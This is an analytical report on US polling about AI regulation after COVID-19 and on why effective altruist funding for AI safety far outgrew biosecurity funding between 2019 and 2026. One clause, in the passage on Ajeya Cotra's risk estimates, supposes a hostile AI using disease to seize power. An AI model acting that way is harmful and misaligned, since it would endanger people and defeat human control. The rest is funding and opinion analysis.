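So far the polls fit the Brookings prediction better than the hypothesis. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive pollster, but Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found similar attitudes in May, when 80% of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

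Comparing the parties is a rough test, because Republicans lost far more confidence in scientists during the pandemic.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in scientists, October 2025 | 90% | 65% |
| Trust CDC recommendations, spring 2025 | 92% | 63% |
| Trust CDC recommendations, spring 2026 | 34% | 67% |
| AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Want more AI regulation, October 2026 | 74% | 61% |
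| Protect the public before promoting innovation, May 2026 | 83% | 77% |

Republicans are less cautious about AI than Democrats in every poll, as the hypothesis predicts, but a majority of them still favours caution each time. The gap also has other possible causes, such as an older dislike of regulation and loyalty to a president who opposes slowing down. If COVID-19 had caused the whole 22-point gap on whether AI is moving too fast, and left Democrats' views unchanged, it would have lowered the overall share who think so from roughly 74% to 64%, because Republicans and people who lean towards them are a little under half of adults. That is a noticeable effect, but a majority would still favour caution.

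The collapse in Democrats' trust in the CDC provides another test of the hypothesis. If support for AI rules depended on trust in the government's health advice, Democrats' support should have fallen sharply too. But 74% still wanted more AI regulation months after only 34% said they trusted the CDC. This suggests that people don't extend their opinion of one agency to everything the government does. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a Democrat can distrust the CDC's current leaders while trusting scientists as much as ever.

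Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in polls since 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the most confident groups, at 57%. That movement was strongly hostile to COVID-19 restrictions, so if the pandemic had left its members with a lasting distrust of federal regulators, they should be among the least confident. They seem to trust this government because they like the people who run it.

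Many people therefore want AI rules but doubt that Washington can write them. When Navigator asked respondents to pick up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, and 17% trusted none of the options. Independent experts probably would not have come first if COVID-19 had turned the public against experts in general.

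The difficulty for AI is that many of the leading experts work for AI companies. Research Agenda's *Public trust in scientists* (2026), a survey of 4,262 British adults, found that trust in scientists depended less on expertise than on whether people felt scientists were on the side of people like them. Only 34% had high trust in scientists at private companies, and 42% in those working for the government. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that 33% of Americans had confidence in tech leaders in November, a lower share than for the other groups it asked about. Warnings about AI may therefore meet some distrust, but much of it is distrust of the industry, which also makes people want rules.

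Broad support does not mean people care very much. In October, 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times as many as in December, but far fewer than the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician can probably still oppose AI rules without losing many votes.

### Who opposes AI rules?

In 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People who supported every COVID-19 restriction could share that fear, so it need not come from the backlash against them. Trump's voters also cared more than Democrats did about competing with China and growing the economy. But in December 2025,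 eight in ten voters overall preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

The fight over state AI laws also looks different from the fight over health powers. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Senate struck it out in 2025. Because Republicans controlled the Senate, this required some of their votes. A House Republican then proposed a temporary moratorium, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. In 2021 Republican legislators had been taking power away from governors and health officials, often in the name of personal freedom. Four years later the Republicans behind the ban wanted to stop state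 legislatures from restricting an industry. Campaigners could present both efforts as resistance to government overreach, but they benefit different people.

The backlash might do more harm to international agreements. In May 2026, voters split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred that the country act alone. Anger at the WHO's handling of COVID-19 may have hardened Republican opinion, and Trump took the country out of the organisation. But many Republicans distrusted international bodies well before 2020, so the pandemic can't be the only cause.

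### Who pays for precaution?

The backlash may have spread so little to AI policy because AI rules burden the public less directly than lockdowns did. Lockdowns restricted everyone at once. People lost wages, missed funerals and taught their children at home, and they knew which officials had given the orders. Rules that make a company test a model or delay its release restrict the company first. The public would mostly wait longer for benefits, and few people would notice that a treatment came two years late because nobody would know when it would otherwise have arrived.

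AI rules are easier to pass than lockdowns because their costs are hidden and voters will not complain much about them. For the same reason, they are easier to get wrong. Companies will complain, since they can measure their losses and afford lobbyists. A backlash against AI rules would therefore probably start in the industry, whereas much of the backlash against health rules came from voters.

AI rules would resemble COVID-19 restrictions more closely if they reached into daily life, for example by limiting the tools people use at work or banning models they run on their own computers. Even among frequent AI users, 62% currently want more regulation, but it has not yet burdened them. In April 2020, weeks after the first lockdowns, 87% of Americans were confident in scientists. By December 2021, after 20 months of disruption and argument, Republicans' confidence had fallen by 22 points.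 Support for AI regulation may also fall once people feel its effects.

### How to measure a spillover

Nobody appears to have measured whether the backlash against COVID-19 restrictions reduced support for precaution on AI. A simple experiment could test part of this question. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a short text about long school closures and mistaken forecasts, one about the weeks governments wasted in early 2020, or one on an unrelated subject. Participants would then say whether they supported a specific AI rule with a stated downside, such as delaying new models by a year, which would also delay some medical advances. With 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference in support of about six percentage points.

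The experiment would only measure the effect of a reminder. If the pandemic had already made everybody more sceptical, the experiment would not detect the change, because all the groups would start from the same lower level. A second study could compare people who lived through different restrictions, such as families in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border whose schools stayed closed for different lengths of time. The researchers would need survey answers from before 2020 to check that the two sides had held similar views on regulation, and they would have to control for party affiliation. Some polling organisations keep standing panels, including the one AP-NORC used in September, and could look for members who had answered suitable questions before the pandemic.

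Both studies should also include a question about another uncertain danger, such as a new food additive. If people who had the longest closures were less willing to restrict both AI and the additive, the pandemic would seem to have changed their attitude to precaution in general. If they differed from others only on vaccines and masks, the backlash would have been limited to public health.

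## When did AI pull ahead of biosecurity in money, staff and opinion?

Well before COVID-19, far more effective altruists worked on AI than on biosecurity. The two causes received about the same amount of money from them until 2019, and AI had a modest lead by 2024. The gap became very large only in 2025. In surveys, biosecurity almost caught up with AI by the end of 2022 and then fell back.

### Money up to 2024

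In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), co-founder Ben Todd estimated that in 2019 effective altruism was spending $41 million a year on biosecurity and $40 million on AI, each about a tenth of its $416 million total. Global health received 44%. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which often pays for three or more years at once, so Todd averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019. Otherwise, its $16 million grant to the Center for Health Security in January 2017 would have made biosecurity funding appear to jump that year and fall in the next two.

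Todd called these figures extremely rough. He guessed that longtermist donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30 million a year, and he split it between causes based on his own impressions. His average of $41 million a year for biosecurity comes to $123 million over three years, but Open Philanthropy had spent less than $100 million on biosecurity in its first five years. So either other donors gave at least $8 million a year to biosecurity or Todd's figure is too high. AI may therefore have been slightly ahead in 2019, but it was not far ahead.

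Some smaller funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, already favoured AI heavily, though their grants were tiny next to Open Philanthropy's.

Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, about 12% of all its giving, according to the *Coefficient Giving* page on Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site that took the figure from a LessWrong post. That averages $42 million a year, only slightly more than Todd's estimate for 2019. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* added up the biosecurity grants in Open Philanthropy's database on 17 February 2024 and got $191 million. By these figures, AI had received about 1.8 times as much as biosecurity. The periods don't match exactly, but a year's difference at either end would not change the ratio much.

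In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the longtermist fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a second large funder. It made $132 million in grants, according to Longterm Wiki, and closed when FTX collapsed that November. This was more than AI and biosecurity together had received in a year, by Todd's estimate. The total covers many causes, so it doesn't show which of the two was ahead in 2022. A trend that starts in 2022 is also misleading, because almost any later year will look like a decline.

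### The jump in 2025

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spent $46 million on technical AI safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). These figures cover research on making AI systems behave as intended and exclude AI policy work. The funder's total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking or giving grants, uses a wider count and puts Coefficient Giving's AI spending in 2025 at about $400 million, more than in the previous eight years combined. The estimate includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, which pays for some work unrelated to AI, and leaves out grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish. The omission may be the larger error, since the bulletin counts only 226 grants, while the technical safety team alone made more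 than 200.

The CEO's letter has no matching total for biosecurity, but the funder's cumulative figures allow a rough estimate. A March 2026 copy of its biosecurity page, kept in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving Grant*, lists more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. Subtracting the February 2024 total of $191 million leaves about $69 million over 25 months, or $33 million a year. By this estimate, AI received about 12 dollars in published grants in 2025 for every dollar that went to biosecurity.

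That ratio could easily be too high, because a few large biosecurity grants may not have been published yet. Even if biosecurity actually received $100 million in 2025, three times the estimate, AI would still have received four times as much.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds, shows a similar gap. Of the $34 million it allocated in 2025, about $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, or 11 to 1. These are midpoints, because some of its 89 grantees work on both problems, and the ratio ranges from about 10 to 1 to 14 to 1 depending on how they are classified. The fund used to support more causes, including nuclear war, and some of the groups it supported then have since switched to AI.

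| Period | Money counted | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019, average per year | Effective altruist donors, Todd's estimate | $40 million | $41 million |
| Up to December 2020, total | Long-Term Future Fund | About $2.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Up to 2024, total | Open Philanthropy | $336 million | $191 million |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.4 million | $2.6 million |
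| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, published grants | About $400 million | About $33 million |
| 2026, expected | Coefficient Giving | Up to $1 billion | Over $100 million |

The AI figure for 2026 is the bulletin's best guess, and Coefficient Giving is more cautious. Its chief executive wrote in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, because some teams would rather spend their time helping to start organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

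Other AI funders are growing too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and the bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $350 million. The bulletin's list adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because the funders also give to one another, but the compiler doubts that this changes the overall picture.

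### Did biosecurity lose money?

The 12-fold funding gap seems to reflect more money for AI rather than cuts elsewhere. For *Historical EA funding data* (2025), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an analyst combined the published grants of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a group of smaller funds. After a reader asked about the longtermist grants, the analyst made a quick breakdown and found that AI had received more money than in the previous five years or so, while other areas had received about the same.

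The breakdown covers only Open Philanthropy's grants. Its "other areas" include biosecurity, scientific research that supports it, and some grants the analyst first classed as miscellaneous. A reader doubted the result because several well-known groups that study global catastrophes had shrunk, including ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a disaster, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But those groups study many kinds of catastrophe, so they can lose funding while a budget for pandemics holds steady.

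The other evidence mostly supports the analyst. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that philanthropists spent about $1 billion a year on biosecurity of all kinds in the early 2020s, and that effective altruist funders provided roughly 4% of this, or about $40 million. Todd's figure for 2019 was $41 million, and the published grants since early 2024 come to about $33 million a year. The $1 billion estimate took no more than 40 hours of work, and its author thought it might be wrong by a factor of two or three. But the three figures for effective altruist spending are similar despite coming from separate methods, and they don't suggest that the pandemic led effective altruists to spend much more on biosecurity before 2026.

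American prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so $41 million in 2019 was worth roughly $52 million in 2025 money. If the $33 million figure is complete, biosecurity's funding fell by more than a third in real terms. Some grants are probably missing, though, so a flat budget or a small real decline seems more likely.

The analyst's finding holds up to 2025, but biosecurity funding has since begun to grow. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026), its biosecurity team expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026, nearly twice Todd's 2019 figure after inflation. AI funding has grown far more, so biosecurity's share has shrunk.

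Those shares apply only to effective altruist money. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each gave more than $300 million a year to biosecurity in the broad sense, mostly for vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how germs cause illness. But effective altruists probably provide over 80% of the philanthropic money for work on the worst pandemics, so a flat budget from them matters more there than it would in a field with many donors.

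### Four ways to misread the grants

The worst problem is that funders publish grants late. *Historical EA funding data* first concluded that effective altruist funding had fallen steadily since 2022. It had only partial data for 2025, which it scaled up according to how complete each funder's list seemed. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. After adding estimates of the unpublished grants, along with money from Longview and another adviser to donors, *Historical EA funding data* no longer showed an overall decline and withdrew its conclusion.

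*EA Grants Database*, a more careful tool launched in February 2026, had a similar problem. It automatically collects the grants that major funders publish. Soon after the launch, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the funder's own site listed several. The developer fixed this quickly, but anyone counting grants the day before would have wrongly found that the funder had stopped giving in the autumn.

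Single grants can also distort yearly totals in a small field. A sample of grants in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* includes $264,000 for the MIT Media Lab, $450,000 for Brown University's Pandemic Center and $3.4 million for SecureBio's project to detect new pathogens. If the yearly total is around $33 million, the SecureBio grant is about a tenth of it, so recording a grant that size in January instead of December can make a good year look like a bad one. This matters less for AI because its grants are now so numerous.

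The hardest problem is deciding which cause each grant belongs to. The same sample includes $2.3 million that the funder filed under AI but gave to Global Shield, a group that campaigns on global catastrophic risks in general. Open Philanthropy's grants list also shows $496,000 for student workshops on both AI safety and biosecurity, filed under a third heading, capacity building. Adding up the AI and biosecurity headings would miss that grant.

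Funding for biosecurity and AI safety increasingly overlaps. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team invited proposals this year for tests of whether AI models can help experts work with dangerous pathogens, and for safeguards against misuse of the models. If it funds such projects, part of its $100 million will also be AI safety money. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity in its programme on "AI resilience". The bulletin's forecast for the foundation this year is $250 million, all of it counted as AI safety funding. If a third of that went to biosecurity, it would be more than $80 million, not far below what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on the cause.

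A careful count would list these joint projects separately. Nobody has done this for all the funders, so the ratios of 11 or 12 to 1 probably overstate the difference for 2025 a little, and will overstate it more for 2026.

### Staff

AI pulled ahead of biosecurity in staff before it did in money. Todd estimated staff numbers from the 2019 EA Survey, which asked respondents which problems they worked on. They could give several answers, so he scaled the results to add up to 100%. Among the most engaged respondents, AI's share was 18% and biosecurity's was 4%, which he converted into about 430 and 96 people.

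The headcounts are less reliable than the percentages. Todd later added a correction saying that his figure of about 2,300 highly engaged people covered a wider group than he had first stated. He also checked the percentages for a somewhat less engaged group and found them so similar that he did not redo the tables. The ratio of 4.5 to 1 is therefore fairly reliable for people who answered the survey, even if the number working on biosecurity was not 96.

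Ord's estimates imply that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. In 2019, people working on AI outnumbered those in biosecurity by more than three to one, but AI did not have more than three times the funding. Todd's figures come to about $427,000 for each person in biosecurity and $93,000 for each person in AI. He described biosecurity as having a lot of funding relative to its staff and AI as balanced, which fits a laboratory safety researcher's complaint at the time that biosecurity was short of people.

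The 18% and 4% are often cited from a talk Todd gave in October 2021. 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism* explains that the talk summarised several of his earlier pieces. The figures were two years old by then, and the 2020 survey had not repeated the question. They describe careers before the pandemic, so they cannot show whether COVID-19 attracted people to biosecurity.

Newer evidence is patchy, but all of it shows AI ahead. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 70 full-time staff working on AI safety, while its biosecurity page listed a team of eight in March 2026. This ratio of about nine to one in grantmaking staff helps explain the difference in spending, since Coefficient Giving's chief executive considers grantmakers' time scarce. The comparison is rough, because the bulletin's figure may include people who also work on other risks.

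Training in AI safety has expanded too. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, to a student summer programme that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which prepares people for careers in the field. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. If so, MATS adds more people to AI safety in a year than Todd thought worked on biosecurity in the whole effective altruism movement in 2019. Not all of them are effective altruists, so some would not have appeared in the survey.

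By 2025 at least one prominent AI grantmaker thought the movement of people into AI had gone too far. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, written while she was still on the staff of the main funder, Ajeya Cotra suggested that a number of generalists, meaning people good at operations, analysis and writing, should switch from AI to biosecurity. She put the existential risk from AI at 20% to 30% and from biology at 1% to 3%, but she thought biosecurity was far more neglected and had plenty of fairly straightforward work, which was much harder to find in AI outside technical research.

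Cotra mostly took the biological figure from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the funder's biosecurity work. She guessed that the figure included people using AI to make a weapon but not a hostile AI using disease to seize power. Defences against disease would also help against such an AI, so her comparison probably favours AI slightly. A reader replied that extinction risk was too narrow a measure, because AI would also affect how good the future is if humanity survives.

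### Opinion

The share of EA Survey respondents who called biosecurity the top priority rose from 4% in 2019 to 6% in 2020, a small change for the first year of a pandemic.

The leaders' views did not shift towards biosecurity either. At a 2020 meeting of people from effective altruist organisations, participants collectively favoured giving 28% of the movement's resources to AI and 9% to biosecurity. Todd estimated the actual shares at 13% and 8%, counting each person's work as worth $100,000 a year. The leaders therefore wanted to more than double AI's share and leave biosecurity's almost unchanged, about five years before funding caught up. Todd noted that many participants worked for longtermist organisations, which may have affected the answers.

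Ordinary members warmed to biosecurity later. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss analysed about 3,000 responses from November and December 2022 and found that ratings for biosecurity had risen sharply since 2020. They compared each pair of causes by the share of respondents who rated one above the other, counting ties as half, so a score of 0.5 is an exact tie. Every pair among global poverty, AI and biosecurity scored close to 0.5, which means biosecurity had nearly caught up with the other two.

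Biosecurity peaked in the surveys in 2022, while climate change and mental health peaked in 2020. A common summary of the surveys, that most causes peaked in 2020 while AI kept rising, is therefore wrong about biosecurity. Elsey and Moss thought COVID-19 might have helped biosecurity, but they were cautious because several other causes also rose, including nuclear security after Russia invaded Ukraine. A general campaign to promote work on existential risks could have had the same effect.

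By the 2024 survey, biosecurity had fallen back and AI had risen to tie with global health for the highest average rating. AI was the top priority for 35% of respondents and biosecurity for 15%. But another 47% rated biosecurity one level below that, so about 62% gave it one of the two highest ratings, compared with roughly 70% for AI. Most respondents thought both deserved a lot of money, and they disagreed mainly about which should come first.

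The 2024 results come from around 1,850 people, many fewer than in 2022, so a shift of a few points between the two years could come from a different mix of respondents.

In December 2023 and January 2024, between the two main surveys, about 600 people said what percentage of the movement's resources they would give to each cause. On average they gave 23.2% to AI and 16.0% to all other existential risks combined, including nuclear war as well as pandemics, or about $1.50 for AI for every $1 for the others. In 2025 the largest funder's published grants came to about $12 for AI for every $1 for biosecurity, so its spending favoured AI much more than respondents on average had two years earlier.

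## Why did AI pull ahead after a pandemic had just happened?

AI's 12 to 1 lead in published grants appeared in 2025, only a few years after a pandemic killed about 25 million people. There are at least seven possible explanations, and they imply different times when the money should have moved.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | Do funders give it as a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Donors already rated AI the larger risk | AI well ahead before 2020, by a steady ratio | Yes, for funding AI at all |
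| AI progress brought the danger closer | AI money rises after big advances | Yes |
| COVID-19 made biosecurity look well funded | Biosecurity money dips in 2021, then recovers when Congress refuses to pay | No, outsiders infer it |
| COVID-19 made pandemics look survivable | Interest in biosecurity falls from 2020 | No, outsiders infer it |
| AI could absorb more people and money | AI grows as its training programmes and research groups grow | Partly |
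| The funders changed | Jumps follow the fortunes of particular donors | Yes, for the collapse of FTX |
| Some work on disease moved into AI budgets | AI totals include projects about pandemics | The grants show it |

COVID-19 is a cause in only two of these explanations. If the others are right, AI would probably have pulled ahead without the pandemic.

### AI's older lead in the rankings

Donors who spend in proportion to risk should have given AI more money from the start, since Ord and most others who ranked the dangers put AI first. The early reasoning of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, shows why they didn't. It reviewed global catastrophic risks in early 2015 and thought only AI might threaten civilisation more than biological risks did, but it made biosecurity its top priority. Governments were spending heavily on biosecurity and philanthropists very little, so a small donor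 might steer a lot of public money. Biosecurity was also complicated enough to need a full-time specialist. AI risk had few researchers, and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to fund their work, so Open Philanthropy couldn't tell which gaps would remain.

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours came to AI by a similar route. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* explains that the charity first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. In 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, the charity decided that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. AI was at the top of its list by early 2020 and still is.

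The ranking of causes hardly changed, so it cannot explain why funding shifted in 2025, but it helps explain which cause gained once donors had more to give. Support for AI is also strongest among the people most committed to the movement's ideas. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in the 2024 survey of effective altruists, people who accepted longtermism, or who were willing to back unlikely projects with enormous payoffs, tended to rate AI higher. Ratings for biosecurity had little to do with either belief. So when committed members decide where to give new money, AI has an advantage that does not come from COVID-19.

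### Faster AI progress

In their own statements, funders mostly point to how quickly AI improved. If dangerous systems arrive sooner, safety research becomes more urgent, because researchers have to finish it before somebody builds a system that people can't control. Faster progress also makes such a system more likely to arrive this century. And more capable models give researchers something to run experiments on.

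Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive did move much earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can learn the range of tasks people can) has fallen from 50 years away in 2020 to five, according to 80,000 Hours. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI scientists, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before.

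Alexander Berger became sole chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the largest longtermist funder, in July 2023. He had worked mostly on global health and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. In the funder's March 2026 letter, he writes that he started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and each time it didn't. He now sees continued fast progress as "the default path rather than an aberration", and concedes that people who expected AGI soon made much more accurate predictions than he did.

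Berger's letter is good testimony because he runs the largest funder and is admitting a mistake. But he wrote it after the jump in AI funding, and people tend to make their motives seem neater in hindsight. He had also given his reasons in earlier years, which reduces this concern. In a footnote, he adds that assuming a trend will continue is the sort of thinking that can drive bubbles.

Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, assessed AI risk on the usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He rated it as more important than before because rapid advances in AI had led him to expect more transformative outcomes. He thought it was still neglected because other philanthropists were giving it little money, even though it was now a common subject in the news. He judged it more tractable because governments were passing laws, holding summits and setting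 up AI safety institutes.

A year later the argument about governments looked much weaker. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that politicians had lost some interest in AI safety, that California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, and that an organised lobby against such rules had appeared. Technical research, meanwhile, had become more productive, because the models were now capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions about dangerous behaviour. He concluded that the funder had been spending too slowly on this research.

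He gave three reasons for the slowness. The funder had struggled to hire senior people and had failed to find an outside expert to run its technical grants. Its earlier technical research grants had been disappointing. It had also been too slow to notice that better models were changing what such research could achieve. In the same review he announced a call for proposals worth at least $40 million. The funder's technical AI safety grants then more than tripled in 2025.

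Berger gave this reason publicly before most of the money moved, so it is less likely to be hindsight. He also explained the delay by pointing to those hiring problems and disappointing grants, without which it would be hard to say why a funder worried about AI waited more than two years after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The funder had also taken AI seriously long before it spent heavily on it. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. Berger calls this prescient. If 10% was enough to start a programme, it isn't surprising that a much higher estimate led to a much larger programme.

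Faster AI progress doesn't explain why biosecurity funding stayed flat. Forecasters think capable AI could make a large human-caused epidemic several times as likely, so the same progress was also a reason to spend more on biosecurity. Berger gives no reason in either review for keeping that funding flat.

### Did the pandemic put donors off?

One possibility is that donors saw governments promise tens of billions of dollars for pandemic preparedness and concluded that biosecurity no longer needed their money. The mechanism is sound, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had considered it in 2015, when it could not predict whether the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would bring major new funding. It planned to watch for this, but said it would be surprised if others soon paid for most of the promising work.

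If COVID-19 had put donors off by bringing in public money, giving should have dipped in 2021, when the White House asked Congress for $65.3 billion, and recovered after Congress refused. The grants show no such pattern, although yearly totals in such a small field are noisy. The new public money also cut the value of an extra dollar by about 29%, which is too little to put off a careful donor.

80,000 Hours thinks it's unclear whether the world is any better prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19, and it did not conclude that governments had taken over the problem. It estimates that total spending against the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion a year, compared with $1.6 trillion for climate change.

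Private investors have shown some interest. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* lists three companies working on biological threats that recently raised $49 million together, more than Coefficient Giving's estimated yearly biosecurity grants. But the paper identifies no likely customers for them besides the government, and the Trump administration had proposed cutting $361 million from the 2026 budget of the main agency that buys such products. Congress ignored that proposal. Even so, a donor who looked at the field in 2025 would hardly have thought it had plenty of money.

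The other possibility is that people saw 99.7% of humanity survive and stopped believing that a pandemic could end civilisation. This would be a natural but poor inference, because COVID-19's fatality rate was low. If effective altruists had made it, their ratings of biosecurity should have fallen from 2020 onwards, but they rose until 2022. Ord did not lower his estimate, and 80,000 Hours uses COVID-19 to argue the reverse. It asks readers to imagine a disease with a fatality rate of 10%, rather than COVID-19's, which it rounds up to 1%, and thinks such a disease could shut down supply chains, cause food shortages and even break down law and order.

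Open Philanthropy's reports from the pandemic year show little reaction to it. *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (2020) and Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, published a year later, both give a total of over $200 million in grants. They also list the same focus areas in the same order, with AI risk directly ahead of biosecurity. Summaries this broad could omit a shift of several million dollars, but they would show a change of strategy.

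Both stories could still be true in a weaker form, in which biosecurity would have grown without COVID-19 and the pandemic held it back by making it look either looked after or less frightening. According to Berger, the funder's grants for catastrophic risks as a whole grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, and biosecurity doesn't seem to have shared much in that growth. The sevenfold figure may exaggerate the trend, because 2019 could have been a low starting point. Nobody has published a list of biosecurity grants that donors considered and refused, so there is no way to check whether the pandemic held the field back. The available evidence suggests that COVID-19 slightly raised interest in biosecurity for a couple of years, and that the interest then faded.

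### Whose money it was, and who could spend it

The FTX Future Fund affected other funders well beyond the grants it made. Open Philanthropy had expected, "very wrongly, in hindsight" as Berger puts it, that the fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropy on catastrophic risks fell by more than half.

Open Philanthropy assumes by default that returns are logarithmic, so the next dollar does twice as much good if the money available halves. When a rival funder collapsed, Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce catastrophic risks therefore looked more than twice as valuable as before.

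It couldn't act on this immediately. Its own assets had also fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered only half of the loss by March 2024. It paused new commitments on catastrophic risks, lifted the pause in early 2023, and then aimed to roughly double its spending in this area over a few years if it could find good enough projects. It began by hiring, since its staff had only doubled while its grants grew sevenfold.

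This explains the timing well, with little growth in 2023 and a lot by 2025. It does not explain the split between AI and pandemic prevention, because the Future Fund had paid for both, and its collapse should have made both look like better investments. Most likely, FTX's collapse and the recovery of the share price determined how much more money there would be for work on catastrophic risks, and AI progress determined where most of it went.

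Wealth from the AI boom probably matters more for the next few years than for 2025. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expects rising AI valuations to give hundreds of people very substantial amounts to donate, with new donations totalling billions of dollars. He thinks the shares could be worth ten times as much again if transformative AI arrives within ten years. People who got rich from AI presumably know more about it than about disease, and many will have thought about its dangers at work. They may therefore favour AI over biosecurity, but that is a guess, and most of their money was still to come when he wrote. The fortune behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants came from Facebook.

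New donors can also change the split between causes even if nobody decides that biosecurity is worse. Berger explained in 2025 that outside donors have their own preferences, so the split reflects his staff's recommendations less than it used to. Donors other than the organisation's main one provided about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025. The public grants database generally leaves this money out, which is another reason to treat the 12 to 1 ratio with care.

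AI safety could also use the money faster. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that technical AI safety work no longer lacked promising research directions but was short of funding and people. Training programmes were producing new researchers, and the funder changed its process to approve grants faster. A decade earlier, it had seen fewer opportunities in AI than in biosecurity, which it judged had room for a full-time grantmaker.

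Individuals also had strong incentives to work on AI. MacAskill writes that technical AI safety jobs at some companies start at around $1 million a year including shares. Tyler John (tylermjohn on the Effective Altruism Forum) suspected that too many people worried about catastrophes had moved into AI because it was new, prestigious and good for their careers. When a reader suggested that the argument that biological threats could cause extinction was simply less convincing, John agreed that it was, but thought that pay and excitement had mattered more, at least for his own choices.

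The same reader also blamed secrecy. People in biosecurity worry that discussing the worst possibilities openly will give somebody ideas, so there are few good ways into the work, and outsiders find it hard to judge the danger. John accepted that this had "smothered a lot of talent development". Secrecy can explain why biosecurity grew slowly, but the field was just as secretive before 2020, so secrecy can't explain a sudden jump in AI funding.

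### Work on disease in AI budgets

Part of the gap comes from counting some pandemic risk as AI risk. In 2024 the funder's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million, about half of its budget, on better tests of what AI systems can do, according to Berger. Governments and AI companies already use some of these tests to measure whether a model could help someone create a pandemic. 80,000 Hours also discusses AI help with biological weapons under the risks from AI.

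Relabelling some AI money as biosecurity would narrow the funding gap but not close it. On rough figures for 2025, AI received about $400 million and biosecurity $33 million, a ratio of 12 to 1. If $25 million of the AI money were really for work on disease, the ratio would fall to about 6.5 to 1 ($375 million to $58 million). That $25 million is almost certainly too high, because only some of the tests concern biology. Making the two causes equal would mean relabelling about $184 million, nearly half of the AI money, and nobody claims that so much of it is for biosecurity.

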